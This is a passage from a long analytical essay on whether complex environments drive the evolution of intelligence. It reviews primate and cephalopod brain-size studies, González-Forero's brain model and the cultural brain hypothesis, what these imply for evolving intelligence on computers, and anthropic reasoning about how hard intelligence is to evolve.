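Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026) argue in *Through Time and Across Traits* that if a larger brain provides a constant benefit while its disadvantages keep growing, selection brings the brain to an optimal size and keeps it there. Growth over a long period requires a problem that keeps growing too, which they call a gradient. The social brain hypothesis can supply one in principle, because better brains allow larger groups, which contain more alliances to keep track of.

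Foraging can also create a feedback loop. Ben-Dor and Barkai propose that early humans preferred to hunt the largest animals, which breed and recover slowly. As these became scarce, people had to catch smaller, faster and more scattered prey. That favoured better hunters, who depleted the large animals further. The arms races between neighbours that Pezzulo and Levin describe work similarly when the neighbours are predator and prey. Whether intelligence can keep growing therefore depends on whether the problem changes in response to the animals that solve it, as it can with prey as well as with social rivals.

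Ben-Dor and Barkai doubt that social competition kept human brains growing for two million years, because that explanation does not identify the food that fueled the growth. It is also circular to explain the brains of extinct species by their group sizes, since researchers estimate those group sizes from brain proportions. Ben-Dor and Barkai acknowledge a difficulty with their own proposal, which is that hunters were depleting the large prey that fed the growing brain. The proposal also assumes that hunting did much to reduce the average size of prey, a claim they defend elsewhere but take as given in this article.

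### Comparing primates

Most tests of these accounts compare brain size, group size and diet across species to see which traits go together. Close relatives resemble one another partly because they inherited the same traits, so ten species of macaque are not ten independent tests. Most of the recent studies correct for this statistically. Researchers also have to decide how to account for body size, because large animals tend to have large brains.

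The best-known result for the social account comes from the psychologist Robin Dunbar. *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992) reported that group size increased with the relative size of the neocortex, but the ecological variables he tested did not. Dunbar suggested that the number of neurons limits how many relationships an animal can keep track of. His follow-up, *Neocortex size and group size in primates*, used neocortex size to predict the group sizes of species left out of the first analysis. The predictions held up, and the extent to which species extracted hidden food did not explain neocortex size.

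Larger samples weakened the case for social life. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) analysed more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size, while group size and mating system did not. Diana Kwon's news report *Study: Diet Contributes to Brain Size* presented this as a challenge to the popular view that sociability led to large brains. Powell and colleagues also found stronger and more consistent links with ecology than with social life, but their results changed when they used different datasets.

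Later studies mostly supported roles for both diet and social life. Chambers and colleagues compared 83 primate species, and some measure of diet appeared in all of their best-fitting models. Brain size was also related to group size and to how tightly the groups held together. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) stated their conclusion in their title, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*.

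Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reanalysed the data that Powell and colleagues had used. They avoided the diet data of DeCasien and colleagues, which they considered inconsistent with other sources. In their best model, body size, group size and a fruit diet all predicted brain size. They therefore found considerable support for the social account, where Powell and colleagues had found little in much the same observations.

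Part of the explanation is that researchers measure brains in different ways. Some use absolute size, others use size relative to the body, and others use the neocortex ratio, which compares the neocortex with the rest of the brain. Shultz and Dunbar collected 44 published studies and counted how many analyses found a relationship with each measure.

| Kind of trait | Absolute brain size | Neocortex ratio | Brain size relative to body |
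|---|---|---|---|
| Group size and other social measures | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 15 |
| Cognitive tests, innovation and cultural behaviour | 8 of 9 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 9 |
| Diet, home range and other ecological measures | 0 of 2 | 1 of 5 | 9 of 20 |

Shultz and Dunbar conclude that absolute brain size and the neocortex ratio reflect what a brain can do, while relative size reflects how large a brain an animal can sustain. The first claim fits the counts well, but the second is weaker, because six of the nine positive ecological results concern the single finding that leaf-eaters have small brains for their bodies. The other ecological measures showed a relationship in only 3 of 13 tests. Shultz and Dunbar also caution that many studies reuse the same brain measurements and that some negative results may never have been published.

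Even a reliable correlation between diet and brain size would be ambiguous. Fruit is harder to find than leaves, which would favour a better memory, but it also contains more accessible energy, which would help to fuel a brain that evolved for some other reason. Dunbar and Shultz prefer the second explanation and regard diet as a constraint that primates had to overcome. Their view is plausible, but a correlation between eating fruit and brain size fits both explanations equally well.

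The skills themselves are also hard to separate. Shultz and Dunbar recorded which of 11 behaviours occur in each of 68 primate genera. Tool use, innovation and extractive foraging tended to occur in the same genera as deception, coalitions and the policing of fights. They think this suggests primates have a flexible, general ability to solve both social and physical problems. If they are right, whatever first favoured the ability need not resemble what animals later used it for.

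The argument about which came first rests on timing. Stable groups appeared when primates became active by day, while tool use and extractive foraging occur in a few lineages, most of which originated fairly recently. This is a good argument against tool use as the original cause of large primate brains. It is a weaker argument against foraging for fruit, which primates could have done without tools.

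### Dunbar's recent work

Dunbar has since defended the social account with new analyses. *What relative neocortex size tells us about social evolution* (Dunbar, 2025) again compares group size with the relative size of the neocortex, this time measured against the whole brain. Across 45 data points, the relationship is statistically significant but accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in group size.

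Dunbar argues that a single trend line through all the data hides several separate steps. He sorted the primates into four clusters with average group sizes of 3.2, 9.0, 17.4 and 34.9. He proposes that small groups can stay together simply by paying attention to one another, medium-sized groups need grooming, and the largest need specialised social skills. But he defined the clusters by how far each group size departed from the overall trend, so they were almost bound to differ in group size. Relative neocortex size is more informative, and it falls from the first cluster to the second, then rises at each of the next two steps.

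He also does not correct for shared ancestry. He says such corrections smooth away the steps he is looking for, and that they never changed the outcome in about 30 earlier tests of brain size against group size. The group sizes involve some judgement. Chimpanzees enter the analysis twice, with communities of 32 and 59, and orang-utans, which usually forage alone, count as members of their wider community.

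Dunbar (2026) examines causation in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*. An old hypothesis holds that when a species evolves a larger body, its brain takes time to catch up. Deaner and Nunn (1999) compared pairs of related primates and found no such lag. Dunbar repeated their test with newer genetic estimates of when each pair separated, and found a lag. In monkeys and apes, the brain then kept growing past the size expected for the body.

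Within pairs, the species with the larger brain for its body tended to live in larger groups (correlation 0.61) and eat more fruit (0.42). Pairs whose species differed in how much they lived on the ground, where predators are a greater danger, also differed in relative brain size. Dunbar infers that predators favoured larger groups, larger groups favoured larger brains, and larger brains favoured larger bodies, which use energy more efficiently. Fruit helped supply the extra energy, since by his figure brain tissue needs about 20 times as much as other tissue.

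The correlation with group size is substantial, but it also depends on the dataset, since Deaner and Nunn found none when they used the same brain measurements with older figures for group size. The evidence for the causal order is weaker. Dunbar tested six possible orders among groups, brains and bodies, and only one was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Six independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 16 per cent of the time by chance, although these six are not independent. The order also does not fit easily with the lag, in which bodies change before brains. Dunbar suggests that larger bodies often come first because they are easier to evolve, and then free the energy for larger brains.

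Dunbar replies that the two studies that found no link between brain size and group size tested what limits brain size, not what selects for it. He and Shultz had argued that allowing for body size changes the question from what a brain can do to why it is larger or smaller than expected. But his own correlation of 0.61 uses brain size relative to body size, so if that measure is misleading, the objection also weakens his result.

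### Other mammals, birds and fish

Outside the primates, the broadest support for the social account comes from a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, by Speechley and colleagues. According to Basava and colleagues, it found that sociality and cognition were positively related in comparisons between species, within species and during development. The relationship was about as strong in other animals as in primates, though most of the studies concerned mammals and birds.

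Studies within one species avoid some of the problems of comparing different species. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018), in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, report that Australian magpies in larger groups do better on cognitive tests. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) describes a similar pattern in the brains of wild fish. However, these differences may arise because growing up in a group affects how the brain develops, and selection can act on them only to the extent that offspring inherit them.

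Carnivores fit the social account poorly. Chambers and colleagues found that brain size in 85 carnivore species was related to home range size and not to social life. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* (2012) recounts that an earlier study had reported a link with sociality, but the link disappeared when other researchers removed the dog family from the analysis. Bears and the weasel family have relatively large brains and live mostly alone. The result also depends on the measure, since the 2012 paper found that social carnivores did not have larger brains overall but did have a relatively larger cerebrum and a smaller cerebellum.

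Basava and colleagues list further exceptions. Among African mole-rats and reptiles, solitary species have larger brains than social ones. Among whales and dolphins, the species that live in mid-sized groups have the largest brains.

### The cephalopod study

Cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) can help test whether large brains require a rich social life. They split from the vertebrate lineage more than 500 million years ago, yet some navigate, solve problems and use tools. Most live alone, breed once and die soon afterwards, and they often eat each other. Basava and colleagues found records of cannibalism in 21 of the 79 species they studied and almost no information either way for the rest.

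The team took its predictions from a mathematical model in which animals can learn from one another or by trial and error. In the model, animals that learn alone can still evolve large brains if their surroundings contain enough food to make learning worthwhile. Brain size should therefore rise with habitat richness, and its relationship with social life should be weak, absent or even negative. The researchers preregistered these predictions, recording them in advance so that they could not adjust them to suit the results.

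They then went through 3,933 papers and recorded up to 115 variables for each species. The 79 species are all those with comparable measurements of adult brains, out of about 820 living cephalopod species. Only habitat, depth and sociality had complete data. The analysis controlled for body length, shared ancestry and how much researchers had studied each species.

| Comparison | Estimated effect on brain size, in standard deviations | Range with 95 per cent probability |
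|---|---|---|
| Living on or near the seafloor instead of in open water | +0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth (per standard deviation) | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Greater maximum depth (per standard deviation) | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Living in schools instead of alone | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |

Species that live on the seafloor or in shallow water thus have larger brains relative to their body size, but social species do not. Octopuses are solitary and have large brains, so they alone might have produced the result for social species, but the estimate barely changed when the team analyzed only the 54 species of squid and cuttlefish. Eleven species that tolerate company without forming schools seemed to have slightly larger brains, but they are too few and too varied to support a conclusion.

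Habitat was a harder test of the hypothesis than social life, because only a clear positive effect of sociality would have contradicted the prediction about social life. A squid in a school need not recognise its neighbours or form alliances with them, so the study cannot show whether a more complicated social life would have enlarged cephalopod brains. But the result does make it very unlikely that large brains always require a complicated social life.

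The team also did not measure how much food each habitat offers, but inferred it from the general richness of shallow water and the seafloor. Earlier researchers had emphasised danger as well as food, because cephalopods have soft bodies and have long competed with fish. The data on predators were too sparse to separate the two. This matters for the argument about stopping points. Both problems count as ecological, but learning to open clams may have a fixed difficulty, while evading fish does not, because the fish are also evolving.

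Basava and colleagues note that rich habitats may favour large brains, but large brains may also allow animals to move into rich habitats, or both may be linked to a third trait. The same uncertainty affects the primate results. Dunbar's 1992 title describes the neocortex as a limit on group size, while in his 2026 paper group size drives the growth of the brain. Both could be true if a need for larger groups favours brains that raise the limit, but a correlation alone can't show whether both are true or only one.

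### Brain size as a stand-in for intelligence

These comparisons all assume that brain size is related to intelligence. Capuchin monkeys have larger brains for their body size than gorillas, but *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that their cognitive abilities do not follow the same order. Absolute brain size seems to predict intelligence better within primates, but it fails between primates and birds because crows and parrots have many more neurons for their brain size. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) argues that matching particular brain regions with particular mental operations is more informative than measuring the whole brain.

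Testing the animals directly would be better, but according to Shultz and Dunbar, researchers have given the standard cognitive tests to fewer than two dozen of about 250 primate species. Basava and colleagues describe one comparison of mammals and birds that did test behaviour, specifically self-control. Absolute brain size predicted the scores, but group size did not. That counts against the social account, although self-control is only a small part of general intelligence.

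### From other animals to humans

Dunbar extends his account to the human lineage, though a pattern that holds across primates may not explain humans. In his data, the early australopithecines had brains about as large as expected for primates of their body size, but from about 2.5 million years ago, brain size in early *Homo* increased much faster than body size. He links this to a move into open country, where predators made large groups more valuable, and to a diet with more meat. However, he cannot observe the size of those groups, and several things changed at around the same time.

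Tools leave direct evidence. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite stone tools made 3.3 million years ago by hominins with ape-sized brains. Toolmaking therefore came before the growth in brain size and could have helped cause it, but more than a million years passed before sustained growth began. Dunbar and Shultz add that tool designs often stayed the same for very long periods and do not follow brain size closely. Ben-Dor and Barkai point to one case where the two do match, a long pause in toolmaking between about 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago that coincided with a pause in brain growth. They suggest that the size of available prey held steady during the same interval, which archaeologists could check.

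Comparative studies cannot settle this question, because only one living lineage has gone from ape-sized brains to human-level general intelligence, and a correlation needs more than one case. The evidence from other animals does rule out a simple version of the premise about complex surroundings, in which a single kind of complexity drives every increase in brain size. It does not show whether our ancestors needed social, material and technological complexity together, or whether one of them was mainly responsible. To go further, researchers have to model how human brains would have grown under each kind of problem.

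## Did selection favour intelligence itself, or was it a by-product?

Comparing species can show that fruit-eaters tend to have larger brains, but not how large a brain a particular way of life would produce. A mechanistic model can show this because it specifies what a brain requires, what it does for the animal and what the animal gives up to have it. In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, the anthropologist McElreath (2018) draws an analogy with racing cars. Measuring many cars might show that engine size varies with weight and shape, but an engineer trying to understand the design would work out from physical laws which combination is best. Researchers can also change one condition in a model and see whether large brains still evolve, which they can't do with extinct species.

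Any such model has to include the disadvantages of a large brain. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, according to *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (2015), and it also makes births difficult and childhoods long.

### How the brain model works

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) sets out a model that later papers call the brain model. It follows a female from birth. At each age she has an energy budget, which she first uses to maintain her existing tissue. The rest goes into growth, and her genes determine how much of it goes to her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body.

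Reproductive tissue produces offspring. Brain tissue learns and remembers skills that bring in more energy. Growing the rest of the body raises the total energy budget. In the model, a kilogram of brain takes 313 megajoules a year to maintain, compared with 30 for a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. A 1.3-kilogram brain therefore needs about 270 kilocalories a day. Selection favours whichever growth schedule leaves the most offspring over a lifetime.

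A female gets energy by meeting challenges of four kinds. Her chance of success is c/(c + d), where c is her competence, which increases with skill, and d is the difficulty of the challenge.

| Challenge | Example | What sets the difficulty | Usual effect on brain size as it replaces ecological challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Foraging alone | The environment | (baseline) |
| Cooperative | Foraging with a partner | The environment | Smaller |
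| Competitive, between individuals | Outwitting a rival | The rival's skill | Larger or smaller, depending on how learning pays |
| Competitive, between groups | Two females against two others | The other pair's skill | Usually smaller |

The outcome also depends on how quickly the benefit of learning new skills diminishes. If it diminishes quickly, a young female's first skills help her a great deal and later ones add little, whereas if it diminishes slowly, new skills go on helping for longer.

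González-Forero and Gardner tried every mixture of challenges, in steps of a tenth, and compared the adults that evolved with real ones. The average woman in their data has a 1.31-kilogram brain and a 51-kilogram body. The best match came from about 60 per cent ecological challenges, 30 per cent cooperative, 10 per cent between groups and almost none between individuals. Brains and bodies of human size evolved only when learning had weakly diminishing returns.

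These percentages do not measure how much each kind of challenge contributed to the size of the human brain. With the same settings, an earlier version of the model that had only ecological challenges produced brains and bodies of Neanderthal size. The social challenges in the best-fitting mixture therefore reduced brain size to the human level.

### Why social challenges did not produce human brains

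Cooperation shrank brains because partners could rely on each other's skills. Suppose a female with a competence of 4 attempts a task with a difficulty of 4, so she succeeds half the time. If she saves energy by growing a smaller brain, and this halves her competence, her success rate when foraging alone drops to 33 per cent. In one version of the model, a pair's competence is the geometric mean of the two partners' (the square root of their product). If her partner still has a competence of 4, the pair's is 2.8, and her success rate drops to 41 per cent, about half as large a fall as when she forages alone. Her partner has the same incentive to save energy, so both end up with smaller brains.

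Competition started arms races, but a female in the model can also stop investing in her brain and reproduce early. *The human brain from ecology and seemingly culture*, González-Forero's post about the work, explains that outcompeting others eventually required such a large brain that early reproduction became the better strategy. In some runs brain size rose and fell in cycles, and in others it collapsed. Where competition between individuals produced large brains, it left too little energy for growth, so bodies were smaller than human ones.

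This weakens the idea that rivalry alone could push intelligence upwards without limit. It is less clear whether this also rules out social life as the main cause of human brain growth. In The Scientist's *What made human brains so big*, the psychologist David Geary questioned whether the model captured how hard it is to live in groups, and called its conclusion "surprising and likely premature". In the same article, the brain-evolution researcher Dean Falk objected that the model leaves out language.

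The model's structure supports Geary's objection. Each social challenge in the model is a single joint task or contest, so females have no relationships to track or alliances to maintain. The chance of survival is also constant, so the model cannot include the protection from predators that is central to Dunbar's account. It tests whether cooperation and competition over food could have enlarged human brains, which is a narrower question than whether social life did.

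González-Forero and Gardner's parameter values may also favour ecological challenges over social ones. Nine parameters, including the energy that memory uses and the effect of skill on foraging, had no firm measured values. The researchers chose values that reproduced human growth well when all the challenges were ecological, and kept those values when they added social challenges. If they had chosen values to fit a mainly social world, social challenges might have had a larger role in the model.

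### Selection for fertility

The 2018 version calculated only the endpoint of evolution. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, also calculated the path to it. The simulation began with females of roughly australopithecine size, whose challenges were mostly cooperative. González-Forero then switched to the conditions that had best matched modern humans. The females immediately grew larger brains without any genetic change, and over the following generations the average adult brain evolved from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms. By one rough conversion, this took a little over three million years.

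The new version can also separate the traits that selection acts on directly from those that change along with them. Fertility in the model is proportional to the amount of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Nothing else directly affects the number of offspring, so a larger brain with the same amount of follicles would bring no advantage. Brains grew because genes that increased brain size also tended to increase the amount of follicles later in life.

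In the model, selection favoured higher fertility but did not directly favour larger brains. Brain size increased anyway because, among the combinations of traits that an animal can grow, higher fertility came with a larger brain. Evolution stops at the most fertile of these combinations, even if selection would still favour higher fertility. Harder foraging and better returns from learning did not change the direction of selection, but they changed which combinations could develop, so that increases in fertility brought larger brains.

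González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, conclude that human brain size is a by-product in the model, like a spandrel, the space between the arches of a building, which exists because the builder wanted arches. The larger brain was still useful, because it held more skills, which brought in energy that could support more follicles. Most people would call that selection for intelligence, since the brain spread because it helped its owners reproduce. The paper uses "direct selection" only for traits that affect survival or fertility without any intermediate step.

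This result also follows from how they set up the model. Because survival is constant and fertility depends only on follicles, nothing else can be under direct selection, which they accept is "perhaps trivial in hindsight". The model therefore shows that brains could have tripled in size without direct selection on them, but it cannot show that this happened. An earlier study concluded instead that selection on brain size itself must have driven the increase, but it assumed that selection on other traits was irrelevant.

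González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite genetic evidence for a link between brains and fertility, such as the many genes that are active in both the brain and the testis. This evidence makes the link plausible, but shared genes do not show which trait selection favoured in our ancestors.

### How far to trust the model

The result depends on several strong assumptions:

- The population consists of females that reproduce by cloning, so there is no competition for mates.
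- A female's chance of surviving from one age to the next is always the same, however skilled she is.
- Adult skill is proportional to brain mass, at about 3 terabytes per kilogram, so a brain cannot improve through better organisation.
- Newborns of every species have brains and bodies of human size.

The assumption about survival is doubtful for at least some animals. In a 2015 experiment by Kotrschal and colleagues, brain size affected how well female guppies survived under threat from predators. If that was also true of early humans, selection could have favoured larger brains directly.

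The assumption about skill matters most for general intelligence. González-Forero and Gardner assumed that skills work equally well in all four kinds of challenge. Their model can explain why an animal would grow an organ that stores a lot of skill, but not why those skills would become general.

The match with the fossils is good but uneven. González-Forero obtained adult brain and body sizes for seven hominin species by changing the mixture of challenges, how learning brings benefits and how partners' skills combine. Six are *Homo* species and fit closely, while *Australopithecus afarensis* fits less well. In the 2018 paper, the researchers also tried two small-brained species, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi*, and found no close match for either. Matching adult sizes is a fairly easy test, because the researchers chose the mixture for each species to fit those same sizes.

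Patterns that nobody fitted separately for each species are better evidence. The model predicts that larger-brained species took longer to reach adult brain size, from 2 or 3 years in *Homo habilis* to more than 12 in Neanderthals and modern humans. It also places the change to weakly diminishing returns after *Homo erectus* and before *Homo heidelbergensis*, around the time when, judging from stone tools, knowledge began to accumulate across generations. The model gets other patterns wrong, with Neanderthal brains reaching full size much too early and the *Homo habilis* brain swinging between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it settles.

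González-Forero and Gómez-Robles present this work as a start and want researchers to compare many models with the same data. That was impractical until recently because one run took about three days, but a run now takes about four minutes.

### When culture and brains drive each other

Weakly diminishing returns are important in the brain model, but nothing in it explains where they come from. González-Forero and Gardner suggest culture as the source. A young forager who has to discover everything alone soon runs out of easy discoveries, while one who can learn from skilled elders can keep improving.

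Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) model this process in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. They assume that larger brains put a greater burden on an animal but can hold more useful knowledge, and that this knowledge helps the animal survive or reproduce. The knowledge can concern food, predators, tools or other group members, and an animal can acquire it by trial and error or by copying others.

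The simulation has 50 groups that start with 10 individuals each and runs for 200,000 generations. Offspring inherit their parent's brain size and tendency to copy, with occasional mutations. They learn from their parent or on their own, and may then learn more by themselves or from other adults. Some move to another group. Each individual then dies or survives to reproduce. An individual with a 50-unit brain and no knowledge has a 25 per cent chance of dying, and one with a 100-unit brain and no knowledge is certain to die. Knowledge reduces the risk, but brain size limits how much an individual can know.

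Three kinds of species evolve, which Basava and colleagues describe as three regimes:

- In the asocial regime, animals learn mostly by trial and error. This is the most common result, and the one that Basava and colleagues tested on cephalopods.
- In the cultural regime, animals learn mostly from others, and larger groups offer them more to learn.
- In the cumulative cultural regime, they depend almost entirely on others and know things that none of them could have worked out alone.

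Muthukrishna and colleagues count a group as having cumulative culture only if an individual with an average brain would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge by trial and error.

Cumulative culture can start a feedback loop. More knowledge keeps more large-brained individuals alive and allows groups to grow. Larger groups have more knowledge to copy, which favours better learners with still larger brains, who can hold more knowledge. The loop can also run backwards. If copying becomes less accurate or there is less to copy, the species can no longer sustain its large brains, and they shrink.

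The model also offers another explanation for the link between brain size and group size in primates. In the simulation, the correlation is 0.72 among species that learn mostly from others and 0.42 among those that learn mostly alone. Large groups form in the model because knowledge provides more food, and they favour large brains because they contain more knowledge to learn, not because their members need to keep track of relationships. The correlation is partly built in, however, since Muthukrishna and colleagues assume that knowledge allows groups to grow.

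This seems to contradict the brain model, in which other people's skills made brains smaller, but the effect depends on how an animal uses those skills. Working with a skilled partner can favour a smaller brain, because a forager who relies on the partner to find food does not need the partner's knowledge. If she instead learns how to find the food, she has to store that knowledge in her own brain, which can favour a larger one.

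### Why cumulative culture is rare

In the simulation, cumulative culture evolved only under a narrow range of conditions. The most important was accurate copying. Suppose each generation keeps a fixed share of what its parents knew and adds one unit of its own. If it keeps 75 per cent, knowledge levels off at 4 units, because the losses equal the additions. At 95 per cent it levels off at 20, and at 99 per cent at 100. Cumulative culture needed almost perfect copying when the populations began with individuals that learned alone, but an accuracy above about 85 per cent was enough under many conditions when the individuals already copied one another.

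Social learning also requires a population with knowledge worth copying. In a population that knows very little, social learners do badly and individuals that learn alone replace them. Cumulative culture therefore needs ancestors that were fairly good at discovering things for themselves, but not so good that copying had little advantage. Knowledge must also be useful enough in their environment to outweigh the disadvantages of large brains.

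Cumulative culture was also most likely when reproduction was fairly equal, with knowledgeable individuals having only a slight advantage in producing offspring. When the advantage was strong, brains grew quickly at first, but the populations filled up with large-brained individuals that learned alone. These populations had too little variation left to switch to copying others, and many died out.

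These thresholds depend on how the simulation works, and Muthukrishna and colleagues say they deliberately made it somewhat harder for social learning to evolve. They also fixed the accuracy of copying in each run, although they expect that selection would have raised it. The real range of conditions may therefore be wider. The model also doesn't fit every pattern well. The correlation between brain size and the length of the juvenile period is 0.61 in primates, but only 0.17 among the simulated social learners.

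The kind of knowledge matters much less. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (2020) argues that any skill could drive the process if it is mentally demanding, requires accurate social learning and helps the learner reproduce. If so, there may be no single account, whether social, ecological or technical, that fits every lineage, because a lineage could enter the loop through any of these kinds of skill.

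### Consequences for running evolution on computers

Even if complex surroundings favour intelligence, the brain model gives a reason to doubt that a complex artificial world would be enough for selection to produce intelligent machines. González-Forero ran the model under the same pressures that had produced human brains, and changed only the starting point, using ancestors that grew small bodies. The brain disappeared, and the population evolved to reproduce early and for a short time.

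Changing a single parameter, such as the energy memory requires or the difficulty of foraging, can also make brain size collapse. A programmer who copied the external pressures of human evolution would still have to get the ancestors, the energy requirements and the rules of growth approximately right. Fossils and living animals provide only some of that information.

According to the cultural brain model, much of what people can do depends on knowledge that no individual could have discovered alone, so someone with a normal human brain who grew up without other people would lack most human abilities. A search that evolves one agent at a time could therefore produce the equivalent of a human brain and still fall far short of human performance. It would need a population whose members learn from one another, and enough time for their knowledge to accumulate.

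Computers have an advantage here because they can copy files without error, while people have to teach and imitate. But copying a whole program preserves only what that program has already learned. For knowledge to accumulate across a varied population, each agent must be able to use what differently built agents have discovered, which is closer to teaching. Engineers can also skip the accumulation by giving a machine the culture humans already have, as they do when they train language models on human writing.

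An engineer can reply that none of this history matters, because a fitness function can reward ability directly. Farmers breed cows for milk yield whether or not a higher yield would help a wild cow reproduce, and biologists have bred guppies for larger brains. A program that solves more problems can leave more copies even if it uses a great deal of energy, and it does not have to grow a body or survive childhood. The engineer can therefore select for intelligence even where nature would have favoured early reproduction.

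This is a good reply to the by-product argument, and it removes much of the need to recreate our ancestors' surroundings, but there are still limits on what selection can reach. In the brain model, evolution stopped while selection still favoured greater fertility, because the rules of growth allowed no further improvement. Evolution under a fitness function that rewards intelligence would stop in the same way if small changes to the programs never made them more intelligent. The engineer can choose a different way of building programs, but first has to find one in which small changes can make them more intelligent.

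Rewarding ability more strongly could also make things worse. In the cultural brain model, strong selection for knowledge produced large-brained individuals that learned alone and made cumulative culture less likely. Always copying the best individual problem-solvers might similarly eliminate agents that are good at learning from others before there is much for them to learn. To avoid this, an engineer could reward whole groups for what they know or keep some weaker agents in the population, but either choice requires some idea in advance of what to preserve.

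## Does one success on Earth show that evolving intelligence is not too hard?

An engineer can select for intelligence only if selection can produce it. Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that evolution produced it without extraordinary luck. The obvious evidence is that evolution succeeded on the only planet we know well, but we would see this even if success required extraordinary luck, because we could not have evolved on a planet where evolution failed to produce intelligence.

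Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities, which they call Non-hard Intelligence and Hard Intelligence. In the first, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce something as intelligent as people. In the second, evolution needs so much luck that this happens on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In both cases, anyone able to ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve will find that it evolved on their own planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can observe only from places where observers have appeared, much as interviewing only lottery winners would make lotteries look easy to win.

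### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How did the coin probably land?

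Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely because the coin is fair. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance of being there if it landed tails. Once you see that you are in one of those rooms, heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, so its probability is 100/101.

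The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence that many observers exist. Tails produces 100 times as many people, so before you see your room number you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Seeing the number then shifts the odds towards heads by the same factor, so you end up thinking heads and tails equally likely.

The two approaches give very different answers about evolution. With only the Self-Sampling Assumption, and with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence does not favour either hypothesis, because every member of the class comes from a planet where evolution succeeded. With the Self-Indication Assumption, someone who began undecided should think Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as likely, because it would produce that many times more people like us. Even if biologists then found evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence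 by a factor of a trillion trillion, the odds against it would still be 10^976 to 1.

But we also observe that our planet is old and that our galaxy shows no sign of other intelligent life. Fewer observers would see this if intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere. The Self-Indication Assumption may therefore favour moderate difficulty over extreme ease, but it still makes it practically impossible that intelligence evolves on only something like one planet in 10^1000.

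Many people think this conclusion rests on too little evidence. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) illustrates the problem with a closely related rule and the example of Alice, who has spent her whole life in a jail cell. She has no idea how often life starts on suitable planets, so she spreads her belief evenly over many orders of magnitude. The rule then makes her 99.9 per cent confident that life starts on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, based only on her own existence and without her having looked at any planets or fossils. Philosophers call this the Presumptuous Philosopher problem. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the Self-Indication Assumption also requires anyone who gives any credence to a universe with infinitely many people like us to become certain of it.

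Brewer and colleagues propose a method that also treats Alice as a random pick from the observers who exist. A larger population makes it more likely that someone exactly like Alice exists, but less likely that she is the one picked, and the two effects cancel. All that remains is the probability that the universe contains any observers at all. If each of N suitable planets produces observers with probability p, this is

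1 − (1 − p)^N

With a million planets, the result is almost 1 when p is one in a thousand, 0.63 when p is one in a million, and 0.01 when p is one in 100 million. Alice's existence is therefore evidence only against values of p well below 1/N.

That makes the figure of 10^1000 less worrying than it looks, since it is credible only if there are about 10^1000 suitable planets. Some cosmological theories do allow a universe that large, or an infinite one. But the objection holds even with much less extreme odds. If evolution succeeds on one planet in a trillion, a universe with a few trillion suitable planets would probably contain observers, and anyone repeating the process would still have to simulate an enormous number of failures.

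Philosophers still disagree about the Self-Indication Assumption, so I would not base the evolutionary argument on it. The alternative is to look for evidence undistorted by the selection effect.

### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Our ancestors must have acquired everything that human-level intelligence requires, however improbable that was. Other lineages need not have acquired the same things. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation, which people could have evolved without. Suppose you think it equally likely that 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets like ours have animals that echolocate. Finding such animals here then makes the 100 per cent hypothesis 100 times as likely as the other.

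The same reasoning applies to clever animals outside our line of descent, such as the molluscs that Moravec cited. The last ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system, so their large brains and good memories evolved separately from ours. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and with elephants about 100 million. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and can pass the mirror test for self-recognition.

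This is convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages. It is good evidence that evolving complex learning and tool use from a simple nervous system did not take extraordinary luck, at least on a planet like this one. How much more it shows depends on what these animals inherited from the ancestors they share with us.

Eyes evolved in many lineages and differ greatly in structure, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of the ancestral worm may likewise have made later intelligence possible, and that feature may have been very unlikely to evolve. The worm certainly had neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once on Earth. Crows and elephants are weaker evidence than octopuses because they also inherited the basic vertebrate brain, including the midbrain circuits for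 approach and escape that Cisek describes.

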